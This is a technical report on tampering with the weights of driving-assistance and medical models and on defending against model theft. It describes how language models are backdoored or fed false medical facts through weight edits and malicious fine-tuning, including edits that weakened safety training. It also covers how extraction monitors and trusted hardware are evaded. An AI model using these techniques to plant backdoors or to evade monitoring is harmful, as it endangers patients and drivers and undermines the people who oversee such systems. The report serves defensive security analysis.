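With a reaction time of 2.5 seconds, a driver could have braked before many of the acceleration crashes. After a steering fault, the car would typically have left its lane before the driver acted, with less than half a second remaining before the collision. Real drivers vary much more than the simulated one. According to *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, a response can take from a fraction of a second to tens of seconds, depending on the person and the situation.

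Emergency braking helps only if it can measure distance reliably. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, tested openpilot 0.9.7 in another simulator with a driver, emergency braking and a copy of the panda's limits. They altered the network's outputs to imitate the effect of misleading stickers on the road or on the car ahead. A wrong weight could produce similar errors. Their simulated brakes start when the time to collision, in seconds, falls below the car's speed in metres per second divided by 3.8.

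For a car at 50 mph behind one at 30 mph, emergency braking starts 5.9 seconds before collision, at a distance of 53 metres. If a changed weight adds 30 metres to the distance the network reports, brakes that depend on the network start only when the true distance is 23 metres, while brakes with their own radar still start at 53 metres. Chen and colleagues conclude that independent sensors are critical for emergency braking. They also note that some cars switch emergency braking off while driver assistance is on. Attacks on steering remained hard to stop, although very alert drivers prevented notably more of the accidents.

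comma.ai's safety model treats a failure to brake differently from an unwanted turn. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* holds that in a system with a supervising driver, "doing nothing is always a safe option", because the driver must never rely on the car to act. By that standard, a changed weight that hides the car ahead does not breach the safety model, even though it may cause a crash. comma.ai's page *Safety* also calls driver alertness "necessary, but not sufficient" for safe use.

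openpilot can sometimes recognise that something is wrong and hand control back. In the tests by Schmedding and colleagues, the commonest reason was that a planner could not find a workable path. This happened in 19.8% of runs with random flips, but in only 4% of runs with flips in the 50 most important weights, which caused hazards nearly nine times as often. Absurd outputs are apparently easier to reject than plausible ones. Neither type of collision occurred in more than 0.3% of runs, and the researchers give the handover much of the credit. They did not test whether a real driver would take over in time.

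The researchers also tested Learning by Cheating, a fully autonomous research model without such checks. Flips in its 50 most important weights caused a collision in 14% of runs, and every hazard led to a collision. The gap between the two systems shows how little margin for error a self-driving car has if its software cannot recognise a fault. It does not measure how much a human driver helps, because the systems drove in different conditions.

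### Brief errors and lasting ones

Timing matters much more for momentary errors. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) tested the self-driving systems Nvidia DriveAV and Baidu Apollo in simulation. They assumed that ECC protected the memory, so they corrupted calculations and the outputs of software modules instead of stored weights.

In 2,400 runs of DriveAV with random faults in the graphics chip's calculations, 1.9% of the faults changed a command to the car, but none caused a hazard. About 7% crashed or froze the software, which a backup system would have to handle. Setting one module's output to an extreme value for a single frame, at a random moment, also caused no hazards, but longer errors sometimes did. In one run, the throttle command stayed at its maximum for 30 frames, or 4 seconds, and the car no longer had time to stop.

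To find dangerous single-frame errors, Jha and colleagues calculated a safety margin:

δ = d_safe − d_stop

The safety margin is d_safe, the distance the car can travel before hitting something, minus d_stop, the distance it needs to stop. An error is critical if it reduces a positive margin to zero or less. The researchers trained a Bayesian network, a model of how each quantity in the driving software depends on the others, to predict the car's motion after an error. In one example at motorway speed, another car cut in and reduced the margin from 20 metres to 2. The researchers then raised the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car crashed.

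In three Apollo scenarios, each of 41 errors could occur at any of 7,200 moments, giving about 295,000 combinations. The method selected 561 of these combinations in less than four hours. When the researchers simulated them, 460 (82%) caused a hazard, nearly always a collision with a pedestrian. The hazards occurred at only 68 of the 7,200 moments.

An attacker who can corrupt only a single frame has to do so at one of a few dangerous moments, whereas a changed weight stays in place until one occurs. This may be why timing the attack added so little in the STAFI experiment.

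### Why accuracy is a poor measure of road risk

Studies of bit flips in image classifiers usually report accuracy. In driving, the timing and duration of errors also matter, as does the direction in which they push the car. Suppose a model processes 20 images a second and places the lane wrongly in 20 of the 2,000 images from a 100-second drive, making it 99% accurate. Smoothing will probably hide the errors if they are scattered, but if they are consecutive, the car steers wrongly for a full second, long enough to move a metre sideways within openpilot's limits.

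The size of one error can also matter more than the number of correct outputs. Learning by Cheating steers towards five points on the road ahead. In one test by Schmedding and colleagues, a fault left four points correct and misplaced the fifth. The car took the corner too wide and hit a wall.

A wrong label may have no effect on the car. Jha and colleagues report that none of the objects misclassified after random faults led to a wrong command, which they attribute to overlapping sensors. The evidence is thin, because they put misclassifications at 0.02% of injected faults, which would be fewer than one misclassification in 2,400 runs. STAFI also found that faults in the weights with the most influence on path accuracy rarely caused hazards, although its tests flipped only sign bits. High accuracy does not rule out tampering, since OneFlip's traffic-sign backdoor hardly lowers it.

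Measurements of the car's movement are more informative. Jha and colleagues recorded how far the car strayed from the centre of its lane and counted 0.8 metres as a hazard. Without faults, Apollo strayed by at most 0.34 metres. With random errors lasting 10 to 100 frames, it strayed by up to 0.7 metres, 10 centimetres short of a hazard.

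## Tampered parameters in medical systems

While a changed weight in a driving model can cause a crash within seconds, one in a medical model may harm a patient months after the wrong answer, and people may not connect the harm with the software. Most published experiments on altered medical models use language models, which doctors might ask about drugs, doses and tests. Researchers have altered these models by editing a single fact or by training them on bad advice.

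### Rewriting one medical fact

In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) inserted false medical facts into language models by changing about 1% of their weights. They tested GPT-J-6B (from 2021), Meta's Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and Meditron-7B, a version of Llama 2 with extra training on medical texts.

Their attack treats part of the model as a look-up table. When the model reads a word such as "insulin", one layer turns it into a list of numbers called a key, k. The next layer multiplies the key by a matrix of weights, W, to get a value, v = Wk, which steers the model towards what it has learned about insulin. The attacker changes W so that the same key produces a value that leads to a false statement. In its simplest form, the change is

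new W = W + (v_false − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Suppose the value has only two numbers. The first makes the model more likely to write that a drug treats high blood sugar, and the second that it treats low blood sugar. The key for insulin is (1, 0), and W turns it into (3, 1), so the model correctly writes "high". To make the model write "low", an attacker changes the value to (1, 3) by adding −2 and 2 to the first column of W, leaving the second column unchanged. A drug with the key (0, 1) keeps its old value, but one with the key (0.6, 0.8) gets 60% of the change. Han and colleagues use a version of the formula designed to limit such side effects.

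In GPT-J, the matrix W has about 67 million weights, or 1.1% of the model. An attacker could not make such an edit with a few bit flips, and so needs either write access to the model file or a way to get a hospital to download an altered copy. Mithril Security used the same kind of edit to make GPT-J name the wrong person as the first man on the moon.

### How well the edits worked

Han and colleagues used GPT-4o to write 1,025 false statements and several test questions for each. A doctor checked 50 of the statements and found that 47 expressed the intended false claim. An earlier version of the research reports the same result for statements written by GPT-3.5, so the doctor may have checked only the older set.

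That earlier version, *Medical Foundation Models are Susceptible to Targeted Misinformation Attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2023), gives the clearest success rates. The table shows its results for GPT-J on 1,038 false statements.

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Model rates the false statement as more likely than the true one | 2.4% | 99.7% |
| The same test with different wording | 3.9% | 95.0% |
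| Longer answers move closer in meaning to the false statement | – | 79.8% |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 7.82 | 7.82 |

The researchers conclude that the edits didn't affect the model's general performance because its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, didn't change. But perplexity is an average over many words, so it could stay the same even if the model had also become wrong about a dozen related drugs. The edits did affect related text. After the researchers inserted the claim that aspirin treats cancer, the model mentioned genes, cells and chemotherapy more often. *Position* (2025), a paper on the dangers of editing language models, cites a similar effect in which one sentence biased against a gender made Llama 3 more biased in most other categories too.

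The 2024 paper also tested Llama-3-8B on questions from the US medical licensing exam, using 1,048 false statements related to them. The altered model gave a different answer to 36.0% of the questions. This figure includes changes from one wrong answer to another, so it does not measure how many correct answers the model lost. The same kind of edit also weakened Llama 3's safety training, raising its compliance with a standard set of harmful requests from 2% to 58%.

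### Edits to newer models

Later research suggests that these edits are less precise than the perplexity figures imply. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, used the same editing method on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, they chose medical exam questions it had answered wrongly and edited in the right answers. The edit worked on only 23% to 50% of the questions. Afterwards, the models got 37% to 44% of a set of off-topic questions wrong that they had previously answered correctly.

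AlphaEdit, a newer method, did less damage. Llama-3.1-8B lost 24% of its correct answers in one test and 13% in the other, compared with 37% and 38% with the older method. An attacker has an easier task than someone correcting a model, because any wrong answer may be enough. But a model that loses even 13% of its correct answers would probably fail an ordinary exam-style check, so a hidden edit may be harder to make than Han and colleagues suggest.

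An attacker can also use an edit to plant a backdoor. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a method called BadEdit did this in models up to Llama-2-13B, and the backdoors survived later fine-tuning. If a hospital downloads an altered model and fine-tunes it on its own records, the backdoor might therefore remain, although the BadEdit tests did not cover medical tasks.

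### Training a model to give harmful advice

Malicious fine-tuning trains the model on hundreds of bad examples, adjusting weights throughout the network rather than making one calculated change to one matrix, as a direct edit does. The attacker doesn't have to find where the model stores a fact, and can use a company's fine-tuning service without seeing any weights. Fine-tuning can also change general behavior, such as how often the model recommends a scan.

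Researchers at the US National Institutes of Health tested parameter tampering in *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) and tested newer models in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025). They collected 1,200 discharge notes from intensive-care patients and generated a normal and a harmful answer for each. The harmful answers argued against a COVID-19 vaccine, prescribed ibuprofen together with the blood thinner warfarin, which can cause serious bleeding, or recommended four kinds of scan whether or not the patient needed them. The researchers fine-tuned models on 1,000 notes and tested them on the other 200.

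Each cell in the table gives the percentage of patients for whom the model made the recommendation, first after training on normal answers and then after training on harmful ones. PMC-Llama is a medical model.

| Recommendation | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3 70B | PMC-Llama 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 99.5 → 20.4 | 100 → 12.9 | 88.6 → 2.5 |
| Ibuprofen with warfarin | 0.5 → 60.2 | 5.5 → 94.5 | 1.5 → 74.1 |
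| Ultrasound | 49.5 → 97.0 | 36.3 → 100 | 23.9 → 84.6 |
| CT | 75.0 → 92.0 | 73.6 → 97.0 | 62.7 → 86.6 |
| X-ray | 71.5 → 98.0 | 87.6 → 100 | 50.8 → 85.6 |
| MRI | 45.5 → 97.0 | 46.8 → 98.0 | 28.4 → 87.1 |

(The last MRI figure comes from the 2024 version. The 2025 version prints 7.06%, which lies outside its own confidence interval and is probably a misprint.)

The altered models recommended ibuprofen to patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers. It took many harmful training examples to produce this behavior. The effect grew as their share of the training data rose, and for CT scans and X-rays it levelled off only when that share reached about 75%.

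An attacker who controls the instructions a model receives may not need to change its weights. When Yang and colleagues added a hidden malicious instruction to GPT-4o's prompt, the model recommended the vaccine to 6.5% of patients and the dangerous drug combination to 61.2%. Checking the model's parameters would not reveal this attack.

### Test scores and traces in the weights

Yang and colleagues compared the altered GPT-4o models with normally trained ones on three standard sets of medical questions. Two of the altered models scored lower than their normal counterparts on at least one set, although the paper concludes that the scores were at the same level. The model trained to prescribe the drug combination scored 61.2% on PubMedQA, which tests understanding of medical research, while its counterpart scored 67.7%. The anti-vaccine model scored 3.7 points lower than its counterpart on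 another set. Both gaps are probably too large to be due to chance. The model trained to recommend too many scans did slightly better than its counterpart on all three sets.

A hospital would struggle to identify an altered model from such scores. One of the normally trained models scored only 61.6% on PubMedQA, almost the same as the model that prescribed the dangerous combination. Comparing a model's recommendations with those of other models wouldn't help much either, because even before any tampering, GPT-4 recommended the vaccine to every patient and Llama-2 70B to only 8%.

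Fine-tuning on bad advice can also cause more general misbehaviour, which might give the attack away. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that models trained on bad advice in one field started to give harmful answers in others. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training the model OLMo 3 7B on wrong advice about cars, careers or education raised the share of its answers that were harmful or otherwise unacceptable from less than 5% to more than 40%. But an attacker may be able to prevent this by adding harmless examples to the training data. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), two models trained on an equal mix of bad medical advice and ordinary chat showed almost no wider misbehaviour.

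A model's weights may show signs of tampering. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.3 by training small additional matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. The largest numbers in these matrices tended to be larger when more of the training answers were harmful. An investigator needs a normally trained version for comparison, because nobody knows in advance how large the numbers should be. A direct edit to the weights is easier to find if the original file is available, because the two files differ in only one matrix.

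The outputs are harder to judge. The researchers report that GPT-4 was less than 1% accurate at distinguishing normal answers from harmful ones. This may mean that GPT-4 recognised fewer than 1% of the harmful answers. It can't be ordinary accuracy on a two-way choice, because guessing would get about 50% right and reversing GPT-4's verdicts would get more than 99%.

### Little evidence on scans, ECGs and monitors

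Published tests of bit flips or other faults in the weights of medical image, ECG or patient-monitoring models are hard to find. *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021) describes a related attack that injected false heartbeats into a healthy volunteer's ECG during the recording, which changed the model's input but not its weights. *Clock Glitch Fault Attacks on Deep Neural Networks and Their Countermeasures* describes an experiment that caused faults in a small, low-power chip by disturbing its timing during a neural network's final calculation. Many portable devices use this type of chip, but the network classified handwritten digits, everyday objects, and cats and dogs rather than medical data.

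Medical image models are probably about as fragile as other image networks, because many use the same architectures. ResNet-50, which lost nearly all its accuracy after two sign flips, is a common starting point for models that read scans. But the published success rates may not hold in hospitals, because those tests mostly used networks with 10 or 1,000 possible answers, while a screening model may have only two, and far more of its patients are healthy than ill.

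### Why average accuracy hides targeted tampering

Suppose a model screens 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have a disease. It finds 90% of the cases and raises a false alarm for 49 of the 980 healthy patients. An attacker then changes its weights so that it finds only 50% of the cases but classifies healthy patients as before.

| | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found | 18 | 10 |
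| Cases missed | 2 | 10 |
| False alarms | 49 | 49 |
| Total alarms | 67 | 59 |
| Accuracy | 94.9% | 94.1% |

Five times as many patients go home with an undetected disease, but accuracy falls by only 0.8 percentage points. A difference of that size between one group of 1,000 patients and the next could easily be chance, and the drop from 67 alarms to 59 wouldn't stand out either. Accuracy can even rise when a model becomes useless. If an attack made this model call every patient healthy, the model's accuracy would rise to 98%, although staff would presumably notice that the alarms had stopped.

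Sensitivity, the share of ill patients the model finds, gives a much clearer warning. A model that normally finds 90% of cases would find 10 or fewer out of 20 by chance only about seven times in a million. But the hospital can calculate sensitivity only after it learns which patients were ill, and the ten patients it sent home may not return until they have symptoms. The supplier can avoid this delay by running the model on stored scans with confirmed diagnoses. It should also check each important disease and group of patients separately, since an attack on one rare tumour could also go unnoticed in the overall sensitivity.

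Language models have the same problem on a larger scale. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents containing a false fact about the spleen. On a test of 14,042 questions from many subjects, the resulting model scored only 0.2 points below a version trained on the true fact. Both versions scored about 8 points below the original model, so the ordinary side effects of further training lowered the score far more than the false fact did.

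Asking a model directly about a fact isn't a complete check either. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu taught eight models false capital cities. When asked directly, the models favoured the false capital at least 96% of the time, but in a guessing game that relied on the same knowledge, their answers led to it only 3% to 21% of the time. For certain countries, some smaller models passed the direct question but still gave answers in the game that led to the false capital. A model that states the correct maximum dose of a drug might therefore still recommend too much to a patient.

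### Whether a clinician would notice

In the screening example, a doctor who reviews only the alarms never sees the ten missed patients. A radiologist who reads all 1,000 scans without knowing the model's answers, and who finds 80% of cases, would find eight of the ten on average. The radiologist may do even better, because tampering can make a model miss an obvious tumour, whereas a working model is more likely to miss tumours that people also find difficult.

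This protection weakens if the radiologist sees the model's answer first. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced graded 82% correctly when it was right and 46% when it was wrong. In the screening example, if a false "normal" result reduced the radiologist's detection rate from 80% to 50%, five of the ten missed patients would go home, rather than two.

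Explaining a model's output may not do much to help clinicians spot wrong advice. In another experiment from 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose the cause of patients' breathing trouble in written cases. The clinicians were 73% accurate on their own, but about 11 percentage points less accurate with advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Showing them which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model made no significant difference. Neither experiment involved tampered weights, but an altered model would expose clinicians to the same kind of confident wrong advice. Language models can also write persuasive reasons for wrong advice. The models altered by Yang and colleagues generated reasons why a vaccine might worsen the patient's existing illness.

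Clinicians are also more likely to notice some types of mistake than others. Any doctor should reject the claim that insulin treats low blood sugar, and a pharmacist or prescribing software would probably catch ibuprofen prescribed with warfarin. A wrong dose of a rarely used drug is harder to spot, especially for a doctor with little time to look it up. Han and colleagues add that if a language model carries out several steps of a task on its own, the user may be unable to trace a mistake to its source. Unnecessary scans are also hard to spot because each request may look sensible for that patient. A hospital is more likely to notice them in its monthly totals, for example if the model starts to recommend an MRI for 97% of patients instead of 46%.

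## Defences against model theft

A supplier can make a model harder to steal by restricting queries, by keeping the stored parameters unreadable, or by disguising the physical traces a chip gives off. If a thief succeeds anyway, the supplier can try to prove that the thief's model is a copy. Researchers have found ways round all of these defences, but some cost so little that a supplier has no good reason to leave them out.

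### Limits on queries

A rate limit caps how many queries an account can send in a given time. It helps only if copying takes many more queries than honest use. The gallbladder model took only 5,000 queries to copy, so a limit strict enough to stop that attack would also block normal use by a busy clinic.

The number of queries needed to copy a model depends on the copy's initial ability. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, trained small language models on answers to mathematics problems. A model that already had the skill gained 9.8 percentage points on a school mathematics test from 100 answers and nothing more from 900. A weaker model gained 7.5 points from 1,000 answers and 15.9 from 10,000. A rate limit therefore most slows a copier who starts with a very weak model.

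Copiers usually get round a limit by opening more accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of sending its Claude models over 16 million requests through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. One reseller ran more than 20,000 such accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

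### Looking for a copier's pattern

Some services look for accounts with unusual queries. PRADA, an early detector, checks whether the distances between an account's queries form a bell curve, as they tend to for ordinary users but often don't for artificially generated queries. SEAT, a later detector, looks for accounts that send many similar queries. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) points out that both rely on one account carrying out the whole attack. If an attacker spreads 5,000 scans over 50 accounts, each account sends only 100, as many as a clinic that sends 200 a day would send in half a day.

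Even a single account can escape notice if its queries look natural. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on language models in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* SEAT and one other detector recognised a copier who generated questions from templates, but could hardly distinguish ordinary traffic from questions that a copier took from existing collections.

A service can also judge each query by its content, so that spreading queries over many accounts does not help the attacker. *FlowGuard* (2026) does this for models that detect intruders in energy systems. A similar check on a radiology service should reject the photographs of mushrooms that Shen and colleagues used to copy CheXagent. But it would probably accept the real ultrasound frames that Raj and colleagues used to copy the gallbladder model.

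Khilar built a monitor that looks for groups of accounts whose queries are unusual in the same way. The test used 17 weeks of real chatbot conversations, plus 50 added accounts that were copying the model and together sent about 1,640 messages a week. In earlier tests, monitors that examined one account at a time had caught almost none of these campaigns. The table shows how often the most robust version of the group monitor raised the alarm.

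| Activity | Weekly tests with an alarm |
|---|---|
| Copying with questions from a mathematics dataset | 100% |
| The same, with half of each account's messages replaced by ordinary ones | 50–57% |
| Copying that builds up slowly while the monitor is learning what is normal | 32% |
| Copying with real users' messages, half of them about mathematics | 4% |
| Honest testers running a mathematics test from ten accounts | 100% |

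The monitor still works fairly well when attackers add ordinary messages, because these make each account look less unusual but don't change the direction in which all the accounts differ from other users. False alarms occurred in about 2% of weeks without copying, or about once a year. Campaigns that escaped every detector gave the weaker model at most 42% of the improvement it got from an undisguised campaign, although Khilar tested this on only one small model and one set of problems.

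The last row of the table is a serious problem for a radiology service, because a hospital testing the service before buying it may look just like someone copying the model. The monitor's task was also easy, since at least 14% of the accounts it watched were copying. When copying accounts made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught them reliably and kept false alarms low. A reseller that passes on real customers' requests may be impossible to detect from queries alone. Anthropic also used internet addresses, shared payment methods and other account data to link accounts.

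### Returning less information, or false information

A service can withhold its probabilities and return only its top answer. This blocks the simplest equation-solving attack, but the copy of the gallbladder model reached 77% accuracy using only top answers. Without the probabilities, doctors can no longer distinguish a scan with a 51% probability of cancer from one with 99%.

A service can also alter its answers slightly to hinder copying. This often failed in tests by Raj and colleagues, and one method made the medical model itself noticeably less accurate. Results on language models are also inconsistent. Liu and colleagues tested three methods that rewrite a model's answers to make them less useful for training a copy. One of them, ADS, hindered a copier who generated follow-up questions but had little effect on two other copying methods. Another, Trace Rewriting, worked more consistently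 but reduced the copies' performance only modestly. Attackers can also try to undo the alterations, and Zhao and colleagues describe one method, D-DAE, that extracted models despite such defences.

An altered answer does much more harm in diagnosis than in shopping. If an online shop changes its recommendations for one request in 50, a few customers see their second-best match for a pair of shoes first, and they can scroll down to the best one. A radiology service that did the same with 200 scans a day would alter the results of four patients a day, and their doctors could not tell which four.

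A defence that alters a model's probabilities while keeping its top answer correct can still change medical decisions, because many of them depend on small probabilities. If doctors order a biopsy whenever the risk of cancer exceeds 10%, changing a patient's reported risk from 12% to 8% cancels the biopsy, even though "benign" is the most likely answer in both cases. Other defences mislead only users with unusual queries, but the scans that look most unusual to the model may come from patients with rare diseases or from a hospital with a new scanner.

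### Encrypted files and verified start-up

Encrypting the model file makes it useless to anyone who copies it without the key, and takes very little computing time. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested a server on which one processor core could encrypt about 13.9 gigabytes a second. At a similar speed, decrypting a model with a billion 8-bit parameters would take less than a tenth of a second. A small chip in a car or scanner would take longer, but it usually has to decrypt the model only at start-up.

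The decryption key is hard to store safely because the device needs it to run the model. If the key is on the same disk as the encrypted model, a hospital administrator can read both. A better design keeps the key in the chip and releases it only after a verified start-up, although researchers got past the start-up checks on Tesla's Autopilot and could extract the key for its weights. Verified start-up can also prevent honest owners from repairing or modifying the software.

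Ordinary encryption protects the weights only until the device loads them. After that, an administrator who can read the running program's memory can copy the weights without the key.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment is a hardware-isolated area meant to keep code and data from the rest of the machine, including its administrators. The processor encrypts the area's memory with a key that the operating system never receives. It can also sign a report, called an attestation, that shows which software the area has loaded. A supplier can check this report before sending the key that decrypts the model's weights, so that a hospital or cloud company can run the model without being able to read it.

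Nvidia's confidential computing extends this protection to graphics cards and encrypts the traffic between the card and the main processor. This should stop the attack by Zhu and colleagues, who recorded a complete model on its way to the card. Asad and Grunseid measured how much the protection slowed language models on Nvidia's B200 data-centre cards.

| Workload | Speed lost |
|---|---|
| Answering queries on one card, optimised software | Under 1% |
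| Answering queries on four cards, optimised software | About 1.5% |
| Answering queries on eight cards, optimised software | About 3% |
| Answering queries on one card, standard software | 35–39% |
| Training on eight cards | 10–13% |

Most of the slowdown with standard software comes from sending the card many small commands, each of which takes at least 12 microseconds longer under encryption. In a simplified test, each step took 2.41 times as long with protection, but only 1.04 times as long when the commands were bundled into one. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in showing that the protection causes little slowdown. They did not test whether it keeps attackers out or measure the extra startup time.

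### What stays exposed when only part of a network is shielded

Some trusted execution environments are too small to hold a whole network. Intel's version for PCs could protect at most 512 megabytes, according to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). On other devices, the protected area covers the main processor but not the chip that runs the network. In either case, a supplier may protect only a few layers and leave the rest in ordinary memory.

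Suppose the nine-parameter network keeps its last three numbers, 1.2, −0.7 and −0.3, in the protected area. An attacker with control of the machine can read the other six. The attacker can also see h₁ and h₂ entering the protected area and the score coming out. For the example patient, this gives the equation

0.72a + 0.10b + c = 0.494

where a, b and c are the hidden numbers. Two more scans usually give enough equations to solve for all three. Shielding the first layer instead doesn't help, because the attacker knows the measurements going in and sees h₁ and h₂ coming out.

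Several shielded layers in a row are harder to work out because the attacker can't see the values between them. But the attacker can copy the other layers exactly and train a replacement for the shielded ones, which is a much better starting point than queries alone. Partial shielding makes the most sense when the exposed layers come from a public model and the supplier's own training changed only the shielded ones. The attacker can still try to train a replacement, but the exposed layers reveal nothing secret.

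### Physical attacks on trusted execution environments

In 2025, researchers disclosed two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that use a small device placed between a server's memory modules and their slots. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both to the deterministic encryption that current server processors use to protect large amounts of memory. With this encryption, the same data stored at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. Someone watching the memory traffic can't read the data directly but can recognise repeated values, and may be able to use them to work out a secret key.

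TEE.fail records traffic between the processor and memory. Earlier research had put the cost of the necessary equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts. They extracted attestation signing keys from fully updated Intel systems and signing keys from a protected program on an AMD system. Battering RAM also exposes secrets, but it does so by making two addresses refer to the same place in memory.

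An attacker with a stolen attestation key can make an unprotected machine look protected. A supplier that checks the attestation would then send its model weights to the attacker. Chuang and colleagues used forged attestations to run programs without protection while still passing Nvidia's check for graphics cards. They did not report stealing a model this way.

Intel and AMD consider attacks like these outside the scope of what their environments protect against. Intel has also indicated that it can't change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. For now, the main defence is to check that the server is in a guarded data centre, where an attacker would struggle to install the device. However, some attacks need only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes BadFuse, which extracted a root attestation secret from the first generation of AMD processors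 with SEV-SNP, AMD's version of this protection. The attacker must be able to run code in outdated firmware on the processor's security chip.

### Masking and balanced layers

Encryption doesn't stop a chip from giving off electromagnetic signals while it computes. Masking makes these signals less useful to an attacker by splitting each weight into random parts. For example, a chip can split the weight 80 into 200 and 136, which add up to 80 in arithmetic that starts again from zero at 256. In this arithmetic, multiplying each part by an input of 3 gives 88 and 152, which add up to 240, the same as 3 × 80. The chip picks a new split each time, so the signal from either part alone reveals nothing about the weight.

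Masking at least doubles the number of multiplications, and operations such as setting negative values to zero need extra steps. An attacker can still combine the signals from both parts of a masked value, but this usually takes many more recordings.

Balancing a network's layers hides its architecture but not its weights. *DNN-Alias* (Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues, 2023) splits large layers and adds layers that don't change the result, until all the layers take similar amounts of time and memory traffic. When the researchers tried to recover the architecture from this timing and memory data, their attack made an average of 5 errors per 100 layers on unprotected networks. With balanced layers and extra running time limited to 20%, it made 170 errors per 100 layers. The count can exceed 100 because extra layers in the attacker's reconstruction also count as errors.

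A second attack, NeuroUnlock, is designed to reverse the disguise. It reduced the error rate to about 90 per 100 layers, below the 100 that the researchers consider secure. Misleading images crafted using the disguised architecture fooled the original network 0.2% of the time, compared with 51% after NeuroUnlock. Images crafted on ResNet-34, a well-known public network, fooled it 88% of the time without any extraction. Hiding the architecture therefore gives little protection if a popular network is a good enough substitute.

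Ahmadi and colleagues put the overall delay at about 1.4 times the original running time. An older method, oblivious memory, hides which addresses a program reads and writes by constantly shuffling the data, but it makes programs about ten times slower. If a driving model normally takes 40 milliseconds per image, a 20% delay raises this to 48 milliseconds, while oblivious memory raises it to 400. A car at 110 km/h travels about 12 metres in 400 milliseconds.

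### Proving that a model is a copy

A watermark is a secret behaviour that the owner trains into a model, such as giving a chosen wrong answer when a certain pattern appears in a scan. It works like a backdoor, except that the owner planted it. To fingerprint a model, the owner looks for inputs, often close to the model's decision boundary, on which it answers differently from independently trained models. This usually doesn't require any change to the model.

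To test a suspected copy, the owner sends it the secret inputs and counts how many answers match. If an unrelated model would match each answer with probability p, the chance of at least k matches among n inputs is

P = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n inputs. Suppose the owner uses 20 scans with three possible answers, so guessing gives p = 1/3. Fifteen or more matches would occur by chance about once in 6,000 tests. But models that honest competitors train on similar scans may match more often than guessing would. If p is 1/2, the same result occurs by chance in 2% of tests. The owner therefore has to measure p on independent models before accusing anyone.

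Watermarks work best against file copying, because an exact copy includes the watermark. Fine-tuning the copy can weaken the watermark, although Zhao and colleagues cite a fingerprint for language models that survived extensive fine-tuning. Distillation can remove a watermark, because a copier who sends only ordinary scans never sees the secret behaviour and so doesn't train the copy on it. In the example with p = 1/3, if the number of matches falls from 15 to 10, the probability of getting at least that many by chance rises to 9%, which is too high to prove copying.

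One defence is to train the model so that the same units handle both watermarked and ordinary inputs. Another is to hide the watermark in the service's ordinary answers, so that anyone who trains a copy on them also trains on the watermark. If a radiology service did this by answering 0.5% of queries wrongly on purpose, a clinic that sent 200 scans a day would get an average of one wrong result a day.

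Language models can carry a subtler signal, such as a slight preference for certain words. Liu and colleagues tested three methods of this kind on copies trained on 1,000 answers. None left a reliable signal across copying methods. One of the three often left no trace, and another sometimes gave a weaker signal for copies of the protected model than for copies of the unprotected one. A separate method, which compares how models answer test questions, did not consistently rank copies above unrelated models.

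A copier can also paraphrase the answers before training on them. Liu and colleagues could clearly weaken only one signal this way. In that case, paraphrasing reduced the copy's accuracy from 58.1% to 56.1% and more than halved a measure of how closely its wording matched the original's. A competitor who wants a working product would probably accept that loss.

Even conclusive proof of ownership comes too late to prevent harm. It may help the owner win compensation or stop sales, but it doesn't correct a misdiagnosis that an unlicensed copy has already made. An attacker who uses a copy only to design misleading road signs has no reason to let the owner test it.

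### Protecting a radiology service and a car

A radiology service knows its customers much better than a chatbot company does. It can check that each account belongs to a real hospital, which makes it hard for someone copying the model to open 50 accounts. It can also compare the number of scans with the number of patients the hospital treats, and reject images that aren't the right kind of scan. The service should return an unaltered answer for every accepted scan, including the probability if doctors use it. Running the model under confidential computing in a guarded data centre protects the weights from other people with access to the servers, and slows the model by a few per cent. A watermark takes little effort to add and is useful if an employee leaks the file, provided the supplier can show that the secret pattern never appears in real scans. A real hospital could still copy the model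 with a few thousand ordinary scans, and the supplier would then have to rely mainly on its contract.

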